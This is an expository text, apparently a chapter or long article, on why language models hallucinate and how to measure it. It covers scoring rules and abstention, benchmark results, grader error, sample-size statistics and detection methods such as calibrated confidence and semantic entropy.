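On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini on the ordinary test, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead when the test makes clear that both models should guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the preprint, reported a similar pattern from an earlier run. The newer model had an accuracy of 22% and an error rate of 26%, compared with 24% and 75% for o4-mini.

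The table also shows how much the willingness to guess contributes to the error rate. A one-sentence instruction about scoring raised GPT-5-mini's wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%, although the model had the same weights, and therefore the same knowledge, in both runs.

The model was also mostly right to abstain. When told to guess, it attempted about 62% more of the questions, but its correct answers rose by only 6 percentage points. Roughly nine in ten of the answers it had held back would have been wrong. A tester can use this comparison to see whether a model is sensibly cautious or is withholding answers it could give.

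### The open-rubric study

Kalai and colleagues then asked whether a change in scoring would make a method for reducing hallucination look worth using. In February 2026 they ran SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which their developers had all released in 2025. The method was a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model sees both answers and judges whether they agree.
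3. If they agree, the user gets the first answer. If not, the user gets "I don't know".

The researchers scored the results with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. In the closed version, the model saw only the question. In the open version, the prompt also stated the scoring rule, rewritten as an equivalent rule that gives partial credit for abstaining. Each cell below gives the average score without the check and then with it.

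| Model | Closed, penalty 0 | Closed, penalty 1 | Open, penalty 0 | Open, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

With closed questions and no penalty for wrong answers, which is the usual way to score, the check made every model look worse because the score counts only right answers. The score at penalty 1 subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, so the difference between the scores at penalty 0 and penalty 1 is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% and right answers from 49% to 42%. Many users would accept that trade, but a leaderboard based on accuracy would show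 only the 7-point drop in right answers.

With an open rubric, the check raised the score at every penalty. At a penalty of 0, the open prompt tells the model never to abstain, so the researchers used a check that picks the better of the two answers instead. The small gains at that penalty don't come from abstaining. At a penalty of 1, the check also helped when the model had not seen the rule. A tester who only wants to stop punishing abstention can deduct points for errors without changing the prompts.

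Stating the rule also lets the model adjust to it. Without the check, Grok 4's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt stated how the answer would be scored. In all but one case, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

They did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so replying "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. If a share $a$ of the answers a model gives are right, its score is negative exactly when

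$$a - (1-a)L < 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad a < \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

When the rule was to answer only above 75% confidence, fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right. When the threshold was 90%, fewer than 90% were right. The check still improved the scores at both penalties, though it needs extra calls to the model for every question.

This is a useful test for any language model because the model doesn't have to state a confidence score. The tester asks the same questions with several stated thresholds and checks whether the model's accuracy on the questions it answers stays above each one. The reference answers must be very accurate, particularly for high thresholds. With a penalty of 9, a correct answer wrongly marked as an error scores −9 instead of 1. If 2% of the reference answers were wrong, a model that got everything right would average 0.80 per question.

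The study shows that accuracy scores penalise one cautious method, but it is limited evidence about what causes hallucination because nobody trained a model under each scoring rule to see whether it learned to guess. OpenAI says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The claim is that developers use these scores to choose data, designs and finished models, much as other people compare systems by headline accuracy, and so end up selecting models that guess. That is plausible.

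Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they question a chatbot. A model could follow open rubrics well and still guess too freely in ordinary conversation, so a tester should also run the closed version, with a penalty that reflects the harm a wrong answer would do in the intended use.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers think no change in scoring can solve the problem. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that every language model must hallucinate. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique from the theory of computation. They list all the models that a computer could run, and all questions. They then define the right answer to the first question as something other than the first model's reply, the right answer to the second as something other than the second model's reply,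 and so on. Every model in the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample. Their system combines a calculator with a database of questions and checked answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold. It answers the questions in the database and well-formed sums, and it never hallucinates because it replies "I don't know" to everything else.

Both results can be true because they rely on different definitions of "hallucination". In the proof by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, any output other than the right answer is a hallucination, including "I don't know". Under the definition used here, an abstention doesn't count. The proof shows that no model can answer every question correctly, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. Kalai and colleagues accept that claim. Their preprint gives the example of decrypting a message without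 the key, where even a very capable system may be able to do no better than abstain.

The counterexample is limited, since few people would use such a narrow system in place of a chatbot. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The preprint describes theoretical work on this trade-off by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) and by Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas (2025).

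A program that has seen some of a manufacturer's part numbers and must write new ones faces a trade-off. If it uses only patterns it is certain about, it will never write some genuine numbers, but if it tries to cover them all, it will invent some. Declining to answer helps with questions that have one answer, but there is much more room for this trade-off in a request for a story, a biography or a list. An error rate of zero means little unless the developer also reports how many requests the system declined.

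It is reasonable to demand almost no hallucinations from a chatbot that answers from a museum leaflet. A general assistant has to work out which questions it can answer, and it will sometimes get that wrong. OpenAI argues that working this out is easier than answering correctly. A small model that knows no Māori can say so when someone asks it a question in Māori, whereas one that knows a little has to judge its confidence each time.

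### Architecture and contact with the world

Another objection is that hallucination comes from how language models are built, so that better incentives would treat only a symptom. The theorem leaves room for this, because a model may misjudge validity for reasons other than missing facts. For questions with exactly one right answer among $C$ choices and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues proved that

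$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac1C\right)\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G)$$

where $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G)$ is the lowest misjudgement rate that any model of the given type can reach.

Their example is the trigram model, a common design in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" with "his mind". Both end in "out of", so the model can't tell them apart. Its $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G)$ is 1/2, and with two choices its error rate must be at least 1/2. More data or heavier penalties for errors wouldn't lower that minimum. Modern models have a milder form of the same problem when counting letters.

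Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou proved in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) that a single layer of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can't reliably combine two facts when there are too many possibilities. For example, it may fail to name someone's grandparent even if the text in front of it states who each person's parents are. Real models have many layers and can write out intermediate steps, so the result doesn't settle what a whole model can do. But it does identify a cause of errors in the network's design that is unrelated to rare facts or scoring.

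A more basic criticism is that a model trained only on text has no contact with the things the text is about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that such a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. On this view, a language model can't check sentences against the world, so it can fail to distinguish false ones from true ones. The database of checked answers has no contact with the world either, which suggests that such contact isn't strictly necessary to avoid hallucination. However, the database depends on people who checked its answers, while a language model learns mostly from text that nobody has checked for it.

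Giving the model a search engine partly addresses this criticism, but right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. Search also won't correct a miscalculation.

These explanations lead to different remedies, so it helps to find out which one applies to a given error. If the model stops making the error when the prompt penalises wrong answers, the problem was at least partly its tendency to guess. If it abstains but should have been able to answer, the fault may lie in its design or in how it stores facts, and a tester can check whether more reasoning or a suitable tool helps. GPT-5-mini's results suggest that the tendency to guess accounts for a large share of wrong answers on short factual questions, but they don't show why the model lacked the answers.

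### Fine-tuning on new facts

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records can make the problem worse. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked Google's PaLM 2 factual questions repeatedly to find out which ones it could already answer correctly, then fine-tuned it on datasets with different shares of facts that were new to it.

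The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. Early in training it had learned few of them, and they did little damage. As it memorised more of them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some about facts it had known. Kalai and colleagues summarise the pattern as a fall in hallucination followed by a rise.

A likely explanation is that each new example shows the model a confident answer that its existing knowledge doesn't support, so the model learns a general habit of answering this way along with the facts. The experiment used short questions and one model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

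The check takes fairly little effort. Before fine-tuning, the developer asks the original model the questions in the new training set and marks those it can't answer. During training, they keep testing it on separate facts it knew at the start. If accuracy on those facts begins to fall while the training loss is still improving, the developer should stop training. If the new facts matter, the developer can avoid the problem by supplying them in the prompt.

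Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". The model then answered fewer questions but was right more often when it did answer, and longer training no longer caused the same drop.

### Training a model to abstain

One drawback of relabelling examples in this way is that the right label depends on the model. A newer model may know the answer to a question that an older one couldn't answer, and the old label would then train it to withhold that answer. Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels because it scores the current model's own responses.

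The penalty formula applies to these rewards as it does to test scores. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else teaches a model to guess. *TruthRL* (2025), by Zhepei Wei and colleagues, describes training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. They reported 28.9% less hallucination than with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, averaged over several sets of factual questions.

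Another approach is to train the model to state how sure it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues had the model give an answer together with a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The reward was

$$r = y - (c - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the average reward is highest when the model states $c = q$, and it then equals

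$$q - q(1-q) = q^2$$

Because $q^2$ grows with $q$, the model also gets a higher reward for choosing the answer most likely to be right. The reward therefore encourages honest confidence without favoring answers the model rates as almost certainly wrong. The software or the user can then apply whatever threshold suits the task, whereas a fixed penalty builds one threshold into the model.

Tests by Kalai and colleagues in February 2026 suggest that developers still make very different choices about when models should abstain. Judging by the scores on closed questions, Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer only about 1% of the time, GPT-5 about 7% and Claude Opus 4.5 about a third. All received the same questions without any instruction about scoring. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy of the four models tested, at 37%, but this rose to 46% when the prompt told it to make its best guess. Without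 that instruction, it answered 30% of the questions wrong, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 28%, so abstaining more often didn't by itself make it the most reliable.

Scoring has also begun to change. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. Under this score, a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold may suit trivia but is far too low for a drug dose.

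Someone testing a finished model should ask the developer how post-training rewarded abstentions compared with wrong answers, and which score the developer used to choose between candidate versions. If abstentions and wrong answers earned the same reward, training favored guessing. If the developer won't answer, the tester can still run the same questions with and without a stated penalty for wrong answers. A model trained to abstain can also learn to abstain too readily. This is likely if a large share of the answers it gives only when told to guess are correct.

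## Measuring how often a language model hallucinates

Testers calculate hallucination rates in several ways, so two models with the same reported rate may give users very different numbers of wrong answers. A tester therefore has to choose a formula before choosing the questions, the grading method and the test size.

### The formula decides the ranking

Suppose we ask three models the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 35 wrong, and declines to answer 5. Model B gets 50 right and 5 wrong, and declines 45. Model C gets 95 right and 4 wrong, and declines 1. In the table, $c$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions.

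| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $c/(c+i+a)$ | 60% | 50% | 95% |
| Wrong answers out of all questions | $i/(c+i+a)$ | 35% | 5% | 4% |
| Wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly | $i/(i+a)$ | 87.5% | 10% | 80% |
| Right minus wrong | $c-i$ | 25 | 45 | 91 |

A is more accurate than B but does worse on every other measure. C gives more right answers than B and fewer wrong ones, so almost any user would be better off with C. But if the tester counts only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, C looks eight times worse than B, because there were five such questions for C and it guessed at four of them.

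That formula shows how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, which matters to a developer training it to abstain, but it doesn't give the chance that a user gets a wrong answer. Someone who has just received an answer would want to know the share of given answers that are wrong, $i/(c+i)$, which is 37% for A, 9% for B and 4% for C. If a developer publishes all three counts, readers can calculate the measure they need.

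### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" that leaves out the questions a model got right. The test behind it, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, then reworded or removed any that were ambiguous or depended on one particular text. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The team also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the questions were hard enough.

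The model under test has no documents or search engine. The prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compares each answer with the reference. If the reference gives the heating value of a type of coke as 24.8, then "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. With $p$ partially correct answers, the two main scores are

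$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

A model with a low hallucination rate can still give more wrong answers than right ones. In the first results, from November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a fairly low rate of 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly. It was wrong on 26% of the other 84%, or about 22% of all questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%. By the formula, it declined or only partly answered 99% of the questions it didn't get right.

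The best net score at launch was 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36. By September 2026 the best score was 44. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. In early November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) listed Gemini 4 Carbon with the best net score (54), Claude Fable 5.1 with the best accuracy (68%) and Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

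Fable's accuracy was 68% and its net score was 46, so it answered about 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's net score was 54 and its hallucination rate was 11%, so its accuracy $c$ satisfies $c - 0.11(100 - c) = 54$, which gives about 59%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |

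Carbon gives about 9 points fewer right answers than Fable and 17 points fewer wrong ones. Fable is therefore the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one. Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly. It made few errors largely because it left so many questions unanswered.

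### HalluHard and the effect of web search

People also ask for long explanations and follow-up answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in this kind of conversation. It starts from 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model writes a follow-up question after each of the first two replies, so every conversation has three rounds. The model being tested is instructed to cite a source for each factual claim.

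For the three subjects other than programming, grading works as follows:

1. A language model extracts individual claims from each reply, together with their sources. The researchers check up to five claims per reply.
2. The software searches the web, opens the cited sources, including PDFs, and picks out the relevant passages.
3. Another model judges whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either is not the case, the claim counts as a hallucination.

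The paper gives the example of a claim that SimpleQA contains questions on "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim cites a real paper, but the cited paper requires answers that do not change over time.

In programming, the grader looks for packages, functions and settings that don't exist, and counts the whole reply as a hallucination if it finds one. The overall average therefore combines the share of replies that are hallucinations in programming with the share of claims that are hallucinations in the other subjects. A true claim with the wrong source also counts as a hallucination, so the average doesn't measure how often statements are false.

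HalluHard's own results are fairly clear about whether web search helps, though secondary accounts of them are not. The table gives the hallucination rates for the two models that HalluHard tested both with and without web search.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
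| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered the average rate by about 16 points for GPT-5.2 and 30 points for Claude Opus 4.5. The rate rose in two of the eight comparisons (GPT-5.2 on legal questions and Opus on programming), but both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

Search reduced faulty references by a larger proportion than it reduced unsupported claims. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share that the cited source did not support fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus, faulty references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported claims from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues think the choice of sources explains much of the difference between the models. Opus cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited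 more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open. A user who checks only that a cited paper exists will miss most of the unsupported claims.

The hallucination rate tended to rise in later rounds, except in programming, where the questions became narrower. Between 3% and 20% of the faulty references from the first round reappeared later, so a test of single questions may underestimate the rate in long conversations.

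Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure things and some about things that did not exist. The models were more likely to decline to answer about made-up artworks and papers than about real but little-known ones. Questions about invented things are easy to write, but a tester who uses only these will probably underestimate how often a model hallucinates.

### Faithfulness to a source

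A tool that summarises documents needs to keep to the text more than it needs to know about the world. Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, runs a public leaderboard that measures how well models do this. Each model must summarise a set of documents using only the information in them. A classifier trained for the task then checks whether each document supports its summary, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries it marks as unsupported. Vectara has since adopted a larger, harder set of documents to challenge the strongest models.

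A model can get a low hallucination rate on a summarization test by copying a few safe sentences from the source, because the rate doesn't count omissions. The tester should also check the summaries' length and read some for missing facts.

*HalluWorld* is a benchmark that needs no grading model. On its 12 hardest grid tasks, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 15.5%. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both with thinking, averaged 17.1% and 17.8%. Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% on one task to 46.1% on another. These rates don't show how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use, because the 12 tasks were chosen from those on which at least five models had hallucinated at least 20% of the time.

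### Two tests repeated over time

A chatbot may answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next. For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Staff graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

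The results were mixed. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old figures as current, or gave a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. TRT Haber, a Turkish news outlet, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and says that the test began in mid-July 2026. It describes several of the errors:

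- Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly said 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, on some days and 2022 on others.
- On 4 August, Gemini said that 12,210 migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526, but that total also included 1 August.
- On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

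A tester who asked the football question only once could have recorded either a right answer or a hallucination. Asking five chatbots 22 questions on each of 70 days would produce 7,700 answers, which is plenty for measuring consistency. Those answers would be much weaker evidence of how often chatbots are wrong in general, because they cover only 22 questions, chosen for a British audience.

Researchers can instead write new questions every day. Stanford HAI's *Reading today's headlines through AI* describes a 14-day test in February 2026 that used 150 new multiple-choice questions a day, based on that day's reporting by six regional BBC services. The best of the six chatbots, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. The test covers many more subjects than Full Fact's but doesn't show whether the answers are stable, and multiple choice is easier because the right answer is among the options.

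Published hallucination rates also go out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each finding's effect size across the models' release dates, and called the finding "expired" if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by September 2026. By that rule, a finding that a fault affects 55% of cases could expire while the fault still affects 11%.

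| Result | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | miscounting letters, inventing references |
| Weakened | 17 | the reversal curse, inventing software packages |
| Persisted | 8 | mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | favouring their own output when judging |

In a 2023 study, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These two models rarely invented references, but some other models still did.

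Although *Nature* reported the retest, it was published as a blog post without peer review, as UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* points out. In the same article, Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, cautions that invented references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimates that there were at least 146,932 such references in 2025.

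HalluHard's much higher figures for faulty references may be consistent with the retest, because they come from older models and more specialised questions and include real works cited with wrong details. Queen and Zou also found that hallucination in niche subjects had declined but not disappeared. The retest is good evidence that a rate from 2023 is a poor guide to current models, but a tester in a specialised field still needs to check the references.

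### Faults in the tests

Some of the errors counted against a model are mistakes in the test's answer key. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong. GPT-5 with thinking and web search scores 95.1% on the test, so wrong reference answers could account for as much as three-fifths of the remaining 4.9%. SimpleQA can therefore no longer separate the best models.

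Selecting hard questions increases the share with wrong answer keys, much as it increased the share of wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard. Suppose 1,000 questions include 30 with wrong keys, and a group of models correctly answers 70% of the sound ones. If a developer keeps only the questions on which the models were marked wrong, 291 sound questions remain along with all 30 faulty ones. The share of wrong keys rises from 3% to about 9%. As with image labels, the items that every model gets wrong are worth checking first. Correct answers can also change over time, as happened when the prime minister changed during Full Fact's test, so each key needs a date.

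A model may also have seen a test's questions and answers in training. This is different from having read the underlying facts, which tests often require. Fan and colleagues, for example, chose research papers from 2023 or earlier so that the models would probably have read them. To check for leaked questions, a test's developer can publish some questions, keep others private and compare the scores. When Artificial Analysis did this with 86 models, their average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there was no sign of memorisation.

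Keeping test questions private doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that Google created the benchmark, which includes a private set, and that a Google model scored highest. A buyer can avoid both this conflict and the risk that a model has trained on the questions by writing their own from records that have never been online.

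Grading models make mistakes too. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from HalluHard by hand. The grading model's verdicts matched the students' consensus on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of judgements about whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of those judgements, so some cases were hard for people to judge as well.

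If the true hallucination rate is $h$, and the grader flags a share $s$ of hallucinations and a share $f$ of sound claims, the measured rate is

$$m = hs + (1-h)f$$

Take a grader that is right about 88% of the time on both kinds of claim, so that $s$ is 0.88 and $f$ is 0.12. If the true rate is 40%, it will report about 42%. If the true rate is 5%, it will report about 16%, and most of the claims it flags will be sound. The lower the rate, the more accurate the grader has to be. A tester who has measured $s$ and $f$ on a hand-checked sample can correct the result with

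$$h = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

A grader may also favour output like its own. Queen and Zou found that this tendency and two others had grown stronger. Such bias is less likely when the grader compares a short answer with a fixed reference, as in AA-Omniscience. But Jackson and colleagues used a Gemini model as the grader, and Gemini models now lead on two of the three measures. Regrading a sample with a model from another company would show whether this bias affects the scores.

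### How many questions are enough

A small test gives only a rough estimate, even with perfect grading. If a model gives wrong answers to a share $r$ of $n$ independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

If a model answers 8 of 200 questions wrong, its measured error rate is 4%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. To cut the margin to 1 point, the tester would need about 1,500 questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model with a 4% rate and one with a 6% rate, the tester would need about 1,900 questions for each model.

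The formula doesn't work when there are no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. The calculation for catching a rare routing fault works instead. After 300 trials without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this upper limit. A supplier who claims a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials without an error to support the claim. After a demonstration with 50 answers and no errors, the true rate could still be nearly 6%.

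Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on several models and found that the net score hardly changed. This shows the score is repeatable on those questions, but a different set of questions on the same topics could still give a different result. Even with 6,000 questions, a score like Claude Fable 5.1's would have a margin of error of about 2 points, so its two-point gap behind Claude Opus 5.5 is weak evidence that Opus is better.

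Claims from one conversation are not independent either, since an early mistake can recur. HalluHard checks up to 1,500 claims per subject, but they come from only 100 conversations, with up to 15 claims in each. If the correlation between errors in the same conversation were 0.2, the claims would carry as much information as

$$\frac{1500}{1 + 14 \times 0.2} \approx 395$$

independent ones. At a hallucination rate of 30%, the margin would then be about 4.5 points instead of 2.3. Given the choice, a tester should use more conversations and check fewer claims in each.

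## Detecting wrong answers from the model's outputs

A measured error rate doesn't show which answers are wrong. If a chatbot gets 4% of questions wrong, someone still has to find the four wrong answers in each hundred, preferably before a user relies on them. Several methods try to do this using only the model's answers or the probabilities of the tokens in them. The method that takes the least work adds one line to the prompt, and the one that takes the most runs a search for every claim.

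### Asking the model how sure it is

A developer can ask the model to state its confidence along with its answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested such scores by giving 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asking for a confidence from 0 to 100%. Some questions needed arithmetic or spatial reasoning, and others needed exact recall of well-known texts. A quarter were practically unanswerable, such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day.

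They used the Brier score, which is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and honestly states 25% scores

$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875$$

Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its confidence scores were either close to 25% or above 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, and the volunteer got a similar score to Gemini 3.1 Pro with fewer correct answers (70.5% compared with 82.7%). This suggests that the volunteer was better at judging which answers to doubt.

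Newer models can still be badly overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. In one test, the 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 83% were right. A filter that accepted every answer with a confidence of 90% or more would have let through about 21 wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely and was better calibrated.

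Kim and colleagues found that models tended to state high confidence in wrong answers and almost no confidence when they had already said they didn't know. A confidence score that only repeats what the answer's wording already shows is of little use for finding confident errors.

### Reading the token probabilities

Token probabilities cost nothing extra to compute, because the model needs them to write the answer. The usual summary is their geometric mean. For an answer of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, this is

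$$\bar p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

Averaging token probabilities can hide the model's uncertainty about the one token that matters. Suppose an answer has 11 tokens, and the model gives the crucial name a probability of 50% and every other token 100%. The geometric mean is $0.5^{1/11}$, or 94%, so the answer looks nearly certain. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) therefore combine the average uncertainty with the highest uncertainty at any point in the answer. They report that this score, which needs only one answer, did about as well as methods that need several.

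Token probabilities also combine uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. When asked for the capital of France, a model may split nearly all its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which are the same answer. Some commercial services don't release these probabilities. A tester can then use an open model to score the text, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the open model's uncertainty, which may differ from that of the model that wrote the answer.

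Post-training can make a model's probabilities less useful for detecting wrong answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training, and counted the wrong answers with a mean probability of at least 95%. They report 10 to 35 times as many after post-training. The size of the increase is uncertain because their tables disagree. For Qwen3-8B, one table shows these errors rising from 50 to 1,768, and another shows them rising from 92 to 924.

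In a public family of models saved after each stage of post-training, both right and wrong confident answers became more common. Right answers above the 95% confidence cut-off rose from 6.5% of all questions to 24.6%, and wrong ones from 0.3% to 3.8%. The share of wrong answers among those above the cut-off therefore rose from about 4% to 13%. This increase is much smaller than the roughly thirteenfold rise in confident wrong answers, but it would still matter to anyone who had set the cut-off using the earlier model.

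### Semantic entropy

Asking the same question several times gives a measure of doubt that depends on meaning rather than wording. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, presented in *Nature*. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model the question ten times, with enough randomness in the choice of tokens for the answers to differ.
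2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The question counts as context, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together. The researchers had another language model, GPT-3.5, judge entailment.
3. Work out the probability $p_k$ of each group. The main version adds up the probabilities of the answers in the group. A simpler version, which works without access to token probabilities, uses the group's share of the ten answers.
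4. Compute the entropy of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

One of the paper's examples is a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug that acts on a mutated protein called KRAS G12C. Suppose six answers name G12C, three name G12D and one names an unrelated protein. The entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The lowest possible value is 0, when all ten answers mean the same, and the highest is $\ln 10$, or 2.30, when no two do. A cut-off of 0.5 would flag this question, even though the most common answer is right.

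If all ten answers wrongly name G12D, they form one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is $-1 \times \ln 1 = 0$. Ten identical right answers also give 0, so the method can't distinguish them from a mistake the model makes every time.

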